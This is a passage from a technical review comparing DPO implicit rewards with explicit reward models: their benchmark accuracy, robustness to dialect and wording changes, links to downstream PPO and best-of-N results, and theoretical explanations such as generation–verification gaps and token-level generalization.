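Training choices alone can produce differences this large. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) trained classifiers from one 8B model on one set of preference data, changing only the learning rate and the number of epochs. Accuracy on the paper's benchmark ranged from 49.8% to 63.5%. The starting checkpoint also mattered. With the same data and the best settings for each, a classifier built on the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.9%, and one built on Meta's instruction-tuned version scored 72.8%. A DPO lead of 2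 to 5 points could easily come from training the classifiers with an unsuitable learning rate or from a worse checkpoint.

### Weighing RM-Bench against the controlled comparison

Some evidence still favors the DPO models. After training on four quite different datasets, they won on answers from GPT-4o, a model newer than any of those datasets. This is a response shift as Lin and colleagues define it, and they found implicit rewards to be weaker under such shifts. The DPO models also led in chat on Normal comparisons. With 183 prompts, a single accuracy has a standard error of at most about 3.7 points, so chance could explain the 6-point lead but not the 22-point lead.

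The evidence for explicit reward models is better controlled, since Lin and colleagues gave both methods the same starting models and tuned both. The overall RM-Bench ranking also favours classifiers. Its top 13 places all go to trained reward models, led by Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B at 70.1%, and the best DPO model, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, is 14th at 64.8%. (That ranking has the same weakness as the RewardBench leaderboard, since the models differ in base model and data.)

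The controlled experiments are better evidence about which reward is generally more accurate on unfamiliar data. But they mostly measured agreement with the preferences of people or GPT-4, whereas RM-Bench's chat section measures whether a scorer detects a false statement. An implicit reward could be worse at predicting preferences but better at detecting false statements. Testing this would require classifiers and DPO models trained from the same checkpoint with equal tuning, then scored on RM-Bench's chat pairs.

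### RewardBench 2 did not score DPO models

RewardBench 2, which Ai2 released in June 2025, does not score any DPO model by its implicit reward. It ranks trained reward models and general-purpose language models prompted as judges. Some DPO models generated answers for the benchmark, and others served as starting points for classifiers.

The format also works for implicit rewards. In five of the six domains, each prompt has four answers, one of them correct, and the scorer must rank the correct one first, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. All four answers belong to the same prompt, so the unknown partition function cancels as it does in a pair. A scorer that beat each wrong answer 80% of the time, independently, would rank the correct answer first only 51% of the time. The sixth domain, Ties, has prompts with several correct answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow.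 It tests whether a scorer ranks every correct answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one correct answer over another.

One experiment by Malik and colleagues bears indirectly on DPO. They trained classifiers from successive stages of Tulu 3 8B on the same preference data. The best classifier built on the version before DPO scored 68.2%, and the best one built on the DPO version scored 68.7%, so the earlier DPO training added almost no accuracy.

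### Changes of dialect, wording and format

Two later studies did include DPO models, and both altered existing test pairs to see how the scores changed. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) examined bias against African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. The researchers used rule-based tools to translate the prompts and answers in 1,843 non-code RewardBench pairs into African American Language. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

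All 17 reward models in the study became less accurate after translation, by about 4 points on average. DPO models and classifiers lost similar amounts. The five DPO models lost 1 to 6 points, with a mean of 3.8, and the twelve classifiers lost 1 to 7, with a mean of 4.0. The drop was statistically significant for three of the DPO models and nine of the classifiers.

DPO models and classifiers differ more in how they score the dialect itself. Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 texts in African American Language, mostly tweets, and human rewrites of them in mainstream English. A separate tool estimated how closely each text resembled African American Language. Nine models, all classifiers, gave lower scores to texts that resembled it more, while all five DPO models gave such texts higher scores. If reward type made no difference, a split this clean would happen about 1% of the time.

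That is suggestive, but the comparison includes only five DPO models, and many of the 17 share base models or training data. The texts also have no prompts, so neither type of model was scoring the kind of input it was trained on. On the translated RewardBench answers, which do have prompts, every model of both types preferred mainstream English. The preference was weaker among the DPO models, at 0.44 to 0.62 standard deviations, compared with 0.49 to 1.03 for the classifiers.

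*Reward Auditor*, which appeared in December 2025, is less informative about reward type because only two of its 26 models use DPO. It makes ten kinds of change to RM-Bench pairs and measures how much each one lowers a model's confidence in the correct answer. Five alter the prompt, for example by adding typos or an irrelevant web link. The other five alter the answers by substituting synonyms, translating, lengthening or adding formatting.

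The two DPO models differed widely on the chat pairs. Tulu-2-DPO-13B was one of only four models with no significant drop from any of the ten changes. SOLAR had significant drops from all five changes to the answers, and adding Markdown caused a drop of 0.91 standard deviations, the largest in the chat audit. Its drops from synonyms (0.27) and translation (0.46) were slightly smaller than the median classifier's. An implicit reward's confidence, unlike its accuracy, depends on β, so the sizes of these drops are only roughly comparable across model types. The two DPO models differ too much for the audit to show whether DPO makes a scorer more or less robust.

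### Does ranking accuracy predict the quality of the trained model?

Benchmark accuracy matters mostly because developers use rewards to improve language models. The simplest use is best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. The other main use is RLHF, usually with the reinforcement-learning algorithm proximal policy optimization (PPO).

Liu and colleagues compared the four Tulu 2.5 classifiers with language models that Ai2 had trained on their rewards with PPO. RM-Bench accuracy correlated with the language models' performance on maths, code and safety tests at 0.55 (p = 0.07), while RewardBench accuracy correlated at only 0.21 (p = 0.51). These p-values are consistent with 12 data points, presumably four models on three kinds of task. Liu and colleagues used Hard accuracy for maths and safety but Normal accuracy for code, on the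 grounds that code answers tend to share a style. Such choices can make a correlation look stronger than it is.

Malik and colleagues had far more data for best-of-N sampling, using 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, the version of Tulu 3 8B before preference training. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the chosen answers' average performance on seven standard tests.

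For PPO, they trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models and found a much looser relationship. They also scored the 17 on RM-Bench and on Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a 2024 benchmark with one part based on people's votes between chatbot answers and another based on correct and incorrect answers to five established tests. The table lists six of the 17, and its last two columns show the average performance of the resulting language model.

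| Reward model: starting model and data | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | PPE votes | PPE correctness | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Tulu and Skywork data | 72.6 | 70.1 | 63.2 | 64.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Tulu data | 69.5 | 70.4 | 63.5 | 64.2 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Tulu and Skywork data | 68.0 | 68.4 | 62.9 | 60.8 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
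| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Tulu data | 60.0 | 66.9 | 63.5 | 60.8 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Tulu data, high learning rate | 49.8 | 66.3 | 59.5 | 57.5 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Tulu data with labels reversed | 6.1 | 33.1 | 36.2 | 40.0 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The language model averaged 54.1 before PPO. Training with a very inaccurate reward model made it much worse, but all the benchmarks would have given that reward model a low score. Above a certain level, accuracy made little difference. Nine reward models that shared the policy's lineage and training prompts scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2, yet the language models trained with them all averaged between 59.5 and 60.7.

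The reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were the best for best-of-16 sampling but barely improved the policy in PPO. Malik and colleagues attribute the small gain to a mismatch with the policy, which came from a different line of post-training. PPE can also miss differences in PPO performance. Two reward models in the table both score 63.5 on its votes, but one led to a PPO result of 59.5 and the other to 56.4. Malik and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the spread of a reward model's scores, which accuracy doesn't measure, affected RLHF.

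*Reward Auditor* reports a stronger link for its own measure. Across ten reward models, larger drops in confidence went with worse PPO results under altered prompts and answers, with a rank correlation of −0.88. However, the ten were five low-risk and five high-risk models, and leaving out medium-risk models tends to inflate a correlation. The paper also compared each language model with one trained on the same reward without the alterations, so the outcome measures robustness more than overall quality.

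A gap of about 3 points between implicit and explicit rewards, as in the matched training by Lin and colleagues, would probably matter for best-of-N sampling but might make no visible difference in PPO. The PPO estimate is extrapolated from explicit rewards, because neither RM-Bench's nor RewardBench 2's PPO experiments used an implicit one. An implicit reward may have an advantage because it comes from the policy's own DPO run and so always shares the policy's lineage. But in the iterative DPO experiment by Lin and colleagues, the explicit reward model had the same lineage and still gave the larger improvement.

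## The first explanations of the accuracy gap and how they were tested

Lin and colleagues found that explicit reward models ranked unfamiliar answers about 3 points more accurately than implicit rewards, but their experiments didn't show why. The main explanation researchers offered in 2024 and 2025 was that DPO gives a model a harder task, because the model has to learn to write good answers as well as judge them.

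### Why writing answers might be harder than judging them

One early explanation for the accuracy gap is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. Computer scientists call this difference a generation–verification gap. An explicit reward model only has to check answers, but a DPO model uses the same probabilities to write answers and to score them, so it might need to learn to write good answers before it can score them accurately. Razin and colleagues trace hints of this idea to two 2024 papers, *RLHF Workflow* by Hanze Dong and colleagues and a paper by Prasann Singhal and colleagues on combining DPO with a separate evaluator.

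Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, turn the idea into a detailed hypothesis. They ask why RLHF often produces better policies than DPO, even though RLHF's reward model learns from the same preference pairs and so can't add any information about what people prefer. They prove that the two methods give the same policy if training finds the exact optimum and the reward models and policies can express the same set of rewards.

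One proposed explanation is that a good reward function is often simpler than the policy that maximizes it, and that neural networks can learn simple functions from fewer examples. RLHF first learns the simple reward function, then uses reinforcement learning to turn it into a policy. DPO must learn the more complicated policy directly from the preference pairs.

The 2023 equivalence theorem doesn't rule this out. It guarantees that some policy encodes any given reward, but the encoding may be much more complicated than the reward itself. Leaving out the reference model and setting β to 1, the best policy's score for a next token $a$ after the text so far, $s$, is

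$$Q(s,a) = \log \sum_{y \text{ that begins with } s,a} e^{r(x,y)}$$

The sum covers every answer that could follow from that token, so these next-token scores depend on how all of those answers would turn out. A reward model can score an answer just once, after it is complete. Swamy and colleagues argue that learning an implicit reward means learning $Q$, which is as hard as learning to generate.

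### The evidence from summarization

Swamy and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia language models. They trained an explicit reward model, an ordinary DPO model, and an implicit reward with no reference model, all from the same fine-tuned starting model and preference data. On held-out pairs, the explicit model was the most accurate, followed by the implicit reward with no reference model, and then DPO. The explicit model was also the best at choosing among several summaries written by a policy.

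This gap appeared on in-distribution pairs, where Lin and colleagues had found no difference in accuracy on average and the implicit reward had sometimes been more accurate. If having to generate answers always made it harder to learn to judge them, the explicit reward model should have been more accurate more consistently on such pairs.

Further evidence comes from two tasks designed to make writing a summary about as easy as judging one. In the first, summaries were only two words long. The second scored summaries by ROUGE-L, which roughly counts how many words of a human-written summary appear in the same order in the new one. A model could judge ROUGE-L perfectly only if it had the human-written summary for each post, in which case it could output that summary.

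Swamy and colleagues gave DPO policies another round of training on their own answers, ranked by the explicit reward model. The extra round improved the policy on ordinary summaries, but it raised the win rate by only about 1% on two-word summaries and didn't help on the ROUGE-L task. The last two results match the hypothesis, but they measure how well the policies write, so they are weak evidence about ranking accuracy. A more direct test would compare the accuracy of implicit and explicit rewards on those two tasks, where the explicit model's lead should disappear if the hypothesis is right.

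### Verifying without generating

In July 2025, Razin and colleagues disputed that this hypothesis explains the accuracy gap. Their Theorem 1 concerns tasks in which every answer is either correct or incorrect. A reward verifies such a task with margin $\delta$ if, for each prompt, every correct answer scores at least $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one. Any positive margin gives 100% accuracy on pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer.

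The theorem is that an implicit reward can do this even if the policy's total probability of writing a correct answer satisfies

$$\pi(\mathcal{C}(x)|x) \le \pi_{\text{ref}}(\mathcal{C}(x)|x)\, e^{\delta/\beta}$$

The proof constructs such a policy by multiplying the reference model's probabilities for correct answers by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, leaving the others unchanged, and then dividing all of them by the partition function $Z(x)$. The log-ratio is then $\delta/\beta - \log Z(x)$ for every correct answer and $-\log Z(x)$ for every incorrect one, so their implicit rewards differ by exactly $\delta$. Since $Z(x)$ is greater than one, dividing by it lowers every probability, so no correct answer's probability grows by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$.

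Suppose $\delta/\beta = 2$ and the reference model has a one-in-a-million chance of writing a correct answer. Because $e^2$ is about 7.4, the new policy's chance is at most 7.4 in a million. The policy's implicit reward ranks every pair correctly, but the policy would need at least about 135,000 attempts on average to write one correct answer.

The result depends on how wide the margin is. At β = 0.1, this example has a margin of only 0.2, which gives the correct answer a 55% chance of winning under the Bradley–Terry model. With a margin of 2, $\delta/\beta$ would be 20 and $e^{20}$ is about 485 million, so a policy constructed the same way would write correct answers 99.8% of the time. The same holds for any policy, because a margin of $\delta$ over every incorrect answer multiplies the odds of writing a correct one by at least $e^{\delta/\beta}$. A policy whose implicit reward ranks every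 correct answer above every incorrect one by a wide margin is therefore a good generator.

This still doesn't let the hypothesis explain accuracy, which doesn't depend on the size of the margins. A trained model also only needs to rank the answers in its test pairs, which are a tiny fraction of all possible answers. It can have wide margins on those pairs by making the incorrect answers much less probable and moving the lost probability to text outside the test.

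### The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment

Razin and colleagues checked the theorem using Hamiltonian cycles, which are easy to verify but hard to find. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Verifying a proposed route only requires looking up each step in the list of connections, but computer scientists widely believe that no method can find such routes efficiently in all large networks.

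Each prompt described a network of 10 points with at least one Hamiltonian cycle. The chosen answer listed the points in an order that formed such a cycle, and the rejected answer listed them in an order that didn't. Both kinds of reward were trained from Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on 1,000 pairs and tested on 200 others. The results are averages over three runs.

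| | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Test accuracy | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Correct cycles generated | – | 0 |

The two rewards differed in test accuracy by fewer than three pairs out of 200, so they were about equally good. The pattern was the same with 8 or 12 points, with more or fewer connections, and with β between 0.005 and 0.1.

The generation test is less precise because the model wrote only one answer per network, or 1,200 in each run. Zero successes in 1,200 attempts suggest a success rate below about 0.25%, but that limit is far above chance. The cycle that the researchers built into each network can start at any of 10 points and run in either direction, so 20 of the 3.6 million possible orderings describe it. A random ordering would match it about once in 180,000 attempts. DPO could have made the model hundreds of times better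 than chance without producing any successes. Even so, the model ranked answers almost perfectly while being practically useless at writing them, which is possible according to the theorem.

### What remains of the generation argument

Theorem 1 shows that a suitable implicit reward exists, whereas Swamy and colleagues make a claim about how many examples a model needs to learn one. An implicit reward might verify answers without generating them and still need more preference pairs than an explicit model to learn to verify. The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment is evidence against this, but only for one artificial task with clear right and wrong answers. Its test networks also resembled the training networks, so it doesn't show what happens under a distribution shift.

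The hypothesis is more convincing as an explanation of policy quality, which is its main purpose. A DPO policy has to write good answers, so one that succeeds once in 135,000 attempts is poor however well it ranks them. RLHF can use the reward model's scores to raise that success rate. Razin and colleagues accept that generation–verification gaps may help explain why RLHF policies outperform DPO policies, but suggest that DPO's sensitivity to exact wording could also contribute.

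Swamy and colleagues also found that RLHF's advantage barely changed when they trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the summarization data. The win rate of the policy trained with an explicit reward model stayed 10 to 12 points above DPO's. Their hypothesis predicts that the gap would vanish with unlimited data, so they conclude that even the full dataset is far too small for DPO to catch up.

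### Overfitting and rewards that grow without limit

Another possible cause is overfitting. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) argue in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that DPO's implicit rewards tend to grow towards infinity. Most preference datasets contain only one judgement per pair, so the chosen answer's recorded win rate is 100%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a win is certain only if the chosen answer's reward is infinitely higher than the rejected answer's. The training loss therefore keeps falling as the difference in reward grows, to 0.007 at a difference of 5 and 0.00005 at 10, but never reaches zero.

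They prove this for a simplified case in which each answer appears in only one pair and has its own adjustable parameter. The loss then approaches its lowest possible value only if the probability of every rejected answer approaches zero. Chosen answers need only a probability above zero, however small, so nearly all of the probability can go to answers that aren't in the training data. A higher β can slow this process but doesn't change the result.

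Reward growth alone can't explain lower ranking accuracy, because multiplying every reward by ten leaves the rankings unchanged. The more relevant problem is that, in this simplified case, the loss doesn't constrain the rewards of answers outside the training pairs, so they could be almost anything. In a real network, answers share parameters, so training on one answer also changes the rewards of others.

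Explicit reward models are under the same pressure, since they train on the same loss. In a simplified setting, Razin and colleagues prove that training drives the loss to zero for both implicit and explicit rewards, which requires the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one to keep growing. Fisch and colleagues argue that explicit models are easier to regularize, that is, to constrain against this kind of overfitting.

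The best evidence against overfitting as the main cause comes from the chat experiments by Razin and colleagues. Both kinds of reward fitted the training data about equally closely, with an average training loss below 0.04 and more than 99% of training pairs ranked correctly, but the explicit reward models were still more accurate on held-out pairs. Overfitting may have played a larger part in the experiments by Lin and colleagues, where only the DPO models were trained on the data a second time.

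### Training DPO to match an explicit reward model

To stop implicit rewards from growing indefinitely, Fisch and colleagues propose reward distillation. Developers first train an explicit reward model, then train the policy so that its implicit reward matches the explicit scores. With $r$ for the explicit reward and $\ell$ for the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model, the loss for two answers is

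$$\Big(\big[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big] - \beta\big[\ell(y_1) - \ell(y_2)\big]\Big)^2$$

If the explicit model scores two answers 3 and 1, the method trains the policy so that their implicit rewards also differ by 2. A difference of 2.5 gives the same loss as one of 1.5, whereas in ordinary DPO the larger difference always gives a lower loss. The method doesn't need preference labels for these pairs, so it can train on many more answers than people have judged. The explicit model can score all the answers in advance, and it doesn't have to be the same size as the policy.

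Distillation also passes on the explicit reward model's mistakes to the policy. Fisch and colleagues therefore add a more cautious version that uses several plausible reward models and trains the policy to do well under the least favourable one. They report that distillation, particularly the cautious version, performed about as well as DPO when the preference data were unbiased and significantly better when the data were biased.

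They summarize these results as differences in the methods' performance and robustness, not in ranking accuracy, so the results don't show whether distillation narrows the gap between implicit and explicit rewards. Training an implicit reward to match an explicit model on a wide range of answers would plausibly make it rank more like that model. But the policy would still compute its score from the probabilities of individual tokens, so the two rewards could disagree about answers unlike those used for distillation.

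### Testing intermediate tokens and the reference model

Razin and colleagues also tested whether either of two other differences between the reward formulas causes the accuracy gap. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback three times for each kind of reward.

The first possible cause is that each token's term in an implicit reward uses the hidden representation of the answer up to that point, not of the complete answer. These representations could be misleading, for example if an answer starts by agreeing with a claim and then rejects it.

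To test this, they trained an explicit reward model on the average of the representations after every token:

$$r(x,y) = \Big\langle u,\ \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{k=1}^{|y|} h_{x,y_{\le k}} \Big\rangle$$

This model behaved much like an ordinary explicit model and kept its advantage over the implicit reward on paraphrased and translated answers. If unfinished text were the problem, its accuracy should have dropped as the implicit reward's did. Razin and colleagues caution that intermediate representations could still matter when the last token completely changes an answer's meaning.

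The second possible cause is the reference model. To test this, they trained a version without it, using only the policy's log-probability. The RewardBench test had removed the reference model only at scoring time. The version trained without it had the same weakness on paraphrased and translated answers as the ordinary implicit reward.

In the summarization experiment by Swamy and colleagues, the reference model made the implicit reward less accurate, which partly conflicts with the results of Razin and colleagues. But the implicit reward without a reference was also less accurate than the explicit model, so neither experiment supports the reference as the sole cause of the gap. It may still contribute in some settings. The two experiments used different models and data, and Razin and colleagues also changed the reward's scale when they removed the reference. Their ordinary implicit reward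 multiplies the log-ratio by a β of 0.01, while their version without a reference uses the full log-probability. That change could have hidden a small effect of the reference.

Neither test changes how the two rewards turn hidden representations into a score. An explicit reward model applies the same vector $u$ to every answer, while an implicit reward uses a different row of the output matrix for each token. Because of this difference, Razin and colleagues looked for the cause of the accuracy gap in the exact wording of the answers.

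## The token-level explanation, 2025: why the implicit reward follows exact wording

Razin and colleagues calculated how one training step on one preference pair changes the score of an answer outside the training data. For an explicit reward model, the change depends on how similar the new answer's hidden representation is to those of the two training answers. For an implicit reward, it also depends on whether the answers contain the same tokens, so the score of a good answer in different words may not rise and may even fall.

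The calculation assumes that training leaves the hidden representations unchanged, so training an explicit reward model changes only its vector $u$, and DPO changes only the output matrix, which turns a representation into next-token probabilities.

### One training step for an explicit reward model

The explicit score is the inner product of $u$ and the answer's representation $h$. Training on a pair whose answers have representations $h^+$ (chosen) and $h^-$ (rejected) moves $u$ in the direction of their difference:

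$$u \leftarrow u + \eta\, g\,(h^+ - h^-)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. The factor $g = \sigma\big(r(x,y^-) - r(x,y^+)\big)$ lies between 0 and 1 and is largest when the model ranks the pair wrongly. Any other answer, with representation $\bar h$, changes its score by

$$\Delta r = \eta\, g\,\langle \bar h,\; h^+ - h^- \rangle$$

The score rises if the new answer's representation has a larger inner product with the chosen answer's than with the rejected one's.

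Suppose representations are two-dimensional, with "yes" at (1, 0), "no" at (−1, 0), "agree" at (0.8, 0.6) and "disagree" at (−0.8, 0.6). A training step on a pair where "yes" is preferred to "no" raises the score of "agree" by $1.6\,\eta g$ and lowers the score of "disagree" by the same amount, even though neither word was in the training pair.

This works only because the made-up representations put "agree" near "yes". Language models tend to represent texts with similar meanings similarly, a claim Razin and colleagues take from earlier research. If the representations mostly reflected something else, such as how formal a word is, the same training step could push "agree" and "disagree" in the same direction.

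### One training step for an implicit reward

An implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so its change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new answer and one from a training answer. Each token has a context, which is the prompt and the part of the answer before it. For token $a$ in the new answer and token $b$ in the training answer, the contribution is

$$\rho(a,b)\,\langle h_{\text{context of } a},\; h_{\text{context of } b} \rangle$$

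The total adds the contributions from the chosen answer's tokens and subtracts those from the rejected answer's tokens. Multiplying this total by $\eta g \beta^2$ scales the change without affecting its direction.

The inner product plays much the same part as in the explicit model. The coefficient $\rho$ is the new element:

$$\rho(a,b) = \mathbb{1}[a=b] - \pi(a|\text{context of } b) - \pi(b|\text{context of } a) + \sum_v \pi(v|\text{context of } a)\,\pi(v|\text{context of } b)$$

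The first term is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. The next two terms subtract the probability of each token in the other's context. The last term sums over the whole vocabulary and is larger when the model predicts similar next tokens in both contexts.

The coefficient can range from −2 to 2. If the tokens match, it is positive, and the new answer gains reward from resembling the chosen one, as it would with an explicit reward model. If the tokens differ, it is often negative, especially when each token would be a likely choice in the other's context.

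Synonyms are often plausible next words at the same point in an answer. If "yes" and "agree" are both plausible, making "yes" more probable takes probability away from "agree", because the probabilities of all possible next words must add up to one. DPO can therefore lower the reward of an answer that means the same as the chosen one.

### An example with four words

Suppose a model can answer a prompt with one of four words, and a training step uses "yes" as the preferred answer and "no" as the rejected one. All four words have the same context, so the inner product is the same in every case and can be set to 1. The sum at the end of the formula is 0.4² + 0.2² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.3.

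| Word | Probability | ρ with "yes" (chosen) | ρ with "no" (rejected) | Net coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.4 | +0.5 | −0.3 | +0.8 |
| no | 0.2 | −0.3 | +0.9 | −1.2 |
| agree | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| disagree | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.0 | −0.2 |

For "agree", the coefficient with "yes" is 0 − 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.3 = −0.4, and with "no" it is 0 − 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.3 = −0.2. Subtracting the second from the first gives −0.2.

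The rewards of "agree" and "disagree" fall by exactly the same amount, so the training step doesn't change how the model ranks them. Both fall because "yes" starts out more probable than "no". Raising "yes" and lowering "no" therefore takes up more probability than it frees, and the remaining words lose a little.

The step helps the model rank a pair correctly if at least one of the words is familiar, but it doesn't change how the implicit reward ranks two new words. "Yes" gains 1.0 relative to "disagree", and "agree" gains 1.0 relative to "no".

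### Theorem 2: accuracy on unseen tokens

Razin and colleagues extend the result from one step to a complete training run in their Theorem 2. It has three main assumptions:

- The hidden representations stay fixed during training.
- Every answer in the training set is one token long.
- Both kinds of reward are capable of ranking every training pair correctly.

The theorem also requires ordinary gradient descent with a small enough learning rate. The test pairs can have any prompts, but their answers must be single tokens that never appear as answers in the training set.

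Under these conditions, both rewards eventually rank all the training pairs correctly. On the test pairs, however, the implicit reward's accuracy stays at exactly 50% throughout training, because it gives both answers in every pair the same reward and each tie counts as half correct.

The proof follows from the output matrix. Write $\Delta U_a$ for the total change in the row for token $a$ since training began. For two one-token answers to the same prompt, the difference in implicit reward is

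$$r(x,a) - r(x,b) = \beta\,\langle \Delta U_a - \Delta U_b,\; h_x \rangle$$

Each training pair changes only the rows for its own chosen and rejected tokens. If neither $a$ nor $b$ appears in the training answers, both changes are zero and so is their difference. More training, a different $\beta$ or a better representation of the prompt would not change this.

For the explicit model, the theorem uses the max-margin separator, the shortest vector that puts every chosen answer in the training set at least 1 point ahead of the rejected one:

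$$u^* = \arg\min_u \|u\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \langle u,\, h^+ - h^- \rangle \ge 1 \ \text{ for every training pair}$$

Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent on this kind of loss gradually turns $u$ towards the direction of $u^*$. After enough training, the explicit model therefore correctly ranks every test pair that $u^*$ does.

The strength of this guarantee depends on the representations. If $u^*$ ranks 95% of the unseen pairs correctly, the explicit model's accuracy will be at least 95%. If the representations place good unseen answers near rejected training answers, $u^*$ could rank most pairs wrongly, and the implicit reward's 50% would be better. The theorem shows that an explicit model can generalize to new words where an implicit reward can't, but not that it always will.

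### The Persona experiment

Razin and colleagues tested these predictions with longer answers and without fixing the representations. They used 80 prompts for training and 40 for testing, all from Anthropic's Persona dataset and related to the trait of agreeableness. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement.

The researchers wrote the answers by hand. The chosen answer always agreed with the statement, and the rejected answer always disagreed. They then tested the models on reworded versions of both answers.

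| | Agreement (chosen) | Disagreement (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Training answers | "A truthful reply is yes" | "Considering the statement, I say no" |
| | "A truthful reply is sure" | "Considering the statement, I say never" |
| | "In my view, the answer is yes" | "My judgement: no" |
| | "In my view, the answer is sure" | "My judgement: never" |
| Paraphrases | "My response would be certainly" | "I lean toward not really" |
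| | "My response would be absolutely" | "I lean toward nope" |

They trained both kinds of reward from each of four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters: Pythia-1B, Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The table gives accuracies averaged over the four models, with three training runs each.

| Answers | Prompts | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
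| Original | Training and new | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrased | Training | 100% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrased | New | 100% | 1.9% |

The implicit reward ranked almost every paraphrased pair in the wrong order, even for prompts in the training data. Learning rates from half to five times the default gave similar results, as did values of $\beta$ from 0.005 to 0.1.

The experiments supported the part of Theorem 2 about explicit reward models. Razin and colleagues calculated the max-margin separator from the representations of the original language models, before any reward training. It ranked all the paraphrased pairs correctly for the instruction-tuned models and about 97% of them for the base models, so the representations already contained the information needed to recognize the new wordings.

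### Why accuracy fell far below 50%

Theorem 2 predicts a tie on unseen words, but the implicit reward in the Persona experiment was wrong about 98% of the time. The difference comes from the experiment's longer answers, and possibly also from training the representations.

When answers are one token long, the chosen and rejected tokens have the same context, so most of the side effects on other words cancel. In longer answers, the two tokens usually have different contexts. For example, the chosen answer in a training pair might end "the answer is yes" and the rejected one "I say no". After "the answer is", the model could give "yes" a probability of 0.4 and "certainly" 0.3, and after "I say", it could give "no" 0.4 and "nope" 0.3. In both cases, the remaining probability is spread thinly over many other words.

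The formula for $\rho$ gives a coefficient of 0 − 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.25 = −0.45 between "certainly" and "yes". The coefficient between "nope" and "no" is the same, but "no" belongs to the rejected answer, so the sign flips and the contribution is +0.45. If the two contexts have unrelated representations, nothing cancels these changes. Training has then lowered the reward of "certainly" and raised that of "nope" when they later appear in similar contexts, even though "certainly" agrees and "nope" disagrees.

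The reversal can be systematic because making "yes" more probable takes probability away from other ways of agreeing, and making "no" less probable leaves more for other ways of disagreeing.

The wording of the paraphrases may have made the reversal worse. Both paraphrases of agreement begin with "My", which is also the first word of half the rejected training answers but none of the chosen ones. DPO would therefore make "My" less probable as a first word. The paraphrases of disagreement begin with "I", which is not the first word of any training answer, so both agreeing paraphrases could get a lower reward on their first token, whatever their meaning. Comparing the rewards token by token, or starting the paraphrases with other words, would show how much of the reversal the first word accounts for.

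The experiment also has only four possible paraphrased pairs, with two paraphrases on each side. The same answer is right for every prompt, so a model that gets one of these pairs wrong will tend to get it wrong every time. An accuracy near 2% shows that a change of wording can completely reverse an implicit reward, but it is a poor estimate of how often this happens. On paraphrased chat data, accuracy fell much less and stayed above 50%.

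### Token probabilities without the answer's own tokens

An explicit reward model has a separate output layer and an implicit one doesn't, so the Persona results alone don't show that the answer's tokens are the cause. Razin and colleagues also tested an explicit generative reward model, which keeps the ordinary output matrix. It reads the prompt and the answer, followed by a question such as "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" Its score is the probability of the word "Yes".

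Like an implicit reward, this score comes from a token probability, but the token is "Yes" for every answer. The answer's wording affects the score only through the hidden representation from which the model predicts "Yes". The corresponding coefficient between a new answer and a chosen training answer ranges from 0 to 2, so, unlike $\rho$, it can't be negative.

These models also ranked every paraphrased pair in the Persona experiment correctly. This is good evidence that the weakness comes from scoring the answer's own tokens and not from using the output matrix. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the generative models used a different training loss, which directly raises the probability of "Yes" for chosen answers and "No" for rejected ones.

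### New prompts with familiar answers

A theoretical result from the year before seems at first to contradict Theorem 2. Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, prove that an implicit reward can generalize well to new prompts. They published a revised version at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 under the title *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*

Im and Li also start with single-token answers and fixed representations. They track the reward margin, which is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. Each training pair changes a new pair's margin in proportion to the inner product of the two prompts' representations, multiplied by a measure of how much the two pairs' answers overlap.

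If the training pair prefers "yes" to "no", the overlap factor for a new pair is:

| Correct ranking in the new pair | Overlap factor |
|---|---|
| "yes" above "no" | 2 |
| "yes" above "disagree" | 1 |
| "agree" above "no" | 1 |
| "agree" above "disagree" | 0 |
| "no" above "yes" | −2 |

These numbers equal the differences between net coefficients in the four-word example. For instance, the coefficients are +0.8 for "yes" and −1.2 for "no", a difference of 2.

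The good result for new prompts and Theorem 2 follow from the same equation. The good result concerns pairs with an overlap factor of 2. Im and Li assume that prompts fall into clusters, such as cautious statements and risk-taking ones, and that every prompt in a cluster has the same chosen and rejected answers. A new prompt from a known cluster resembles the training prompts there and has exactly the same answers, so training on them raises its margin. Theorem 2 concerns pairs with an overlap factor of 0, for which the margin never changes.

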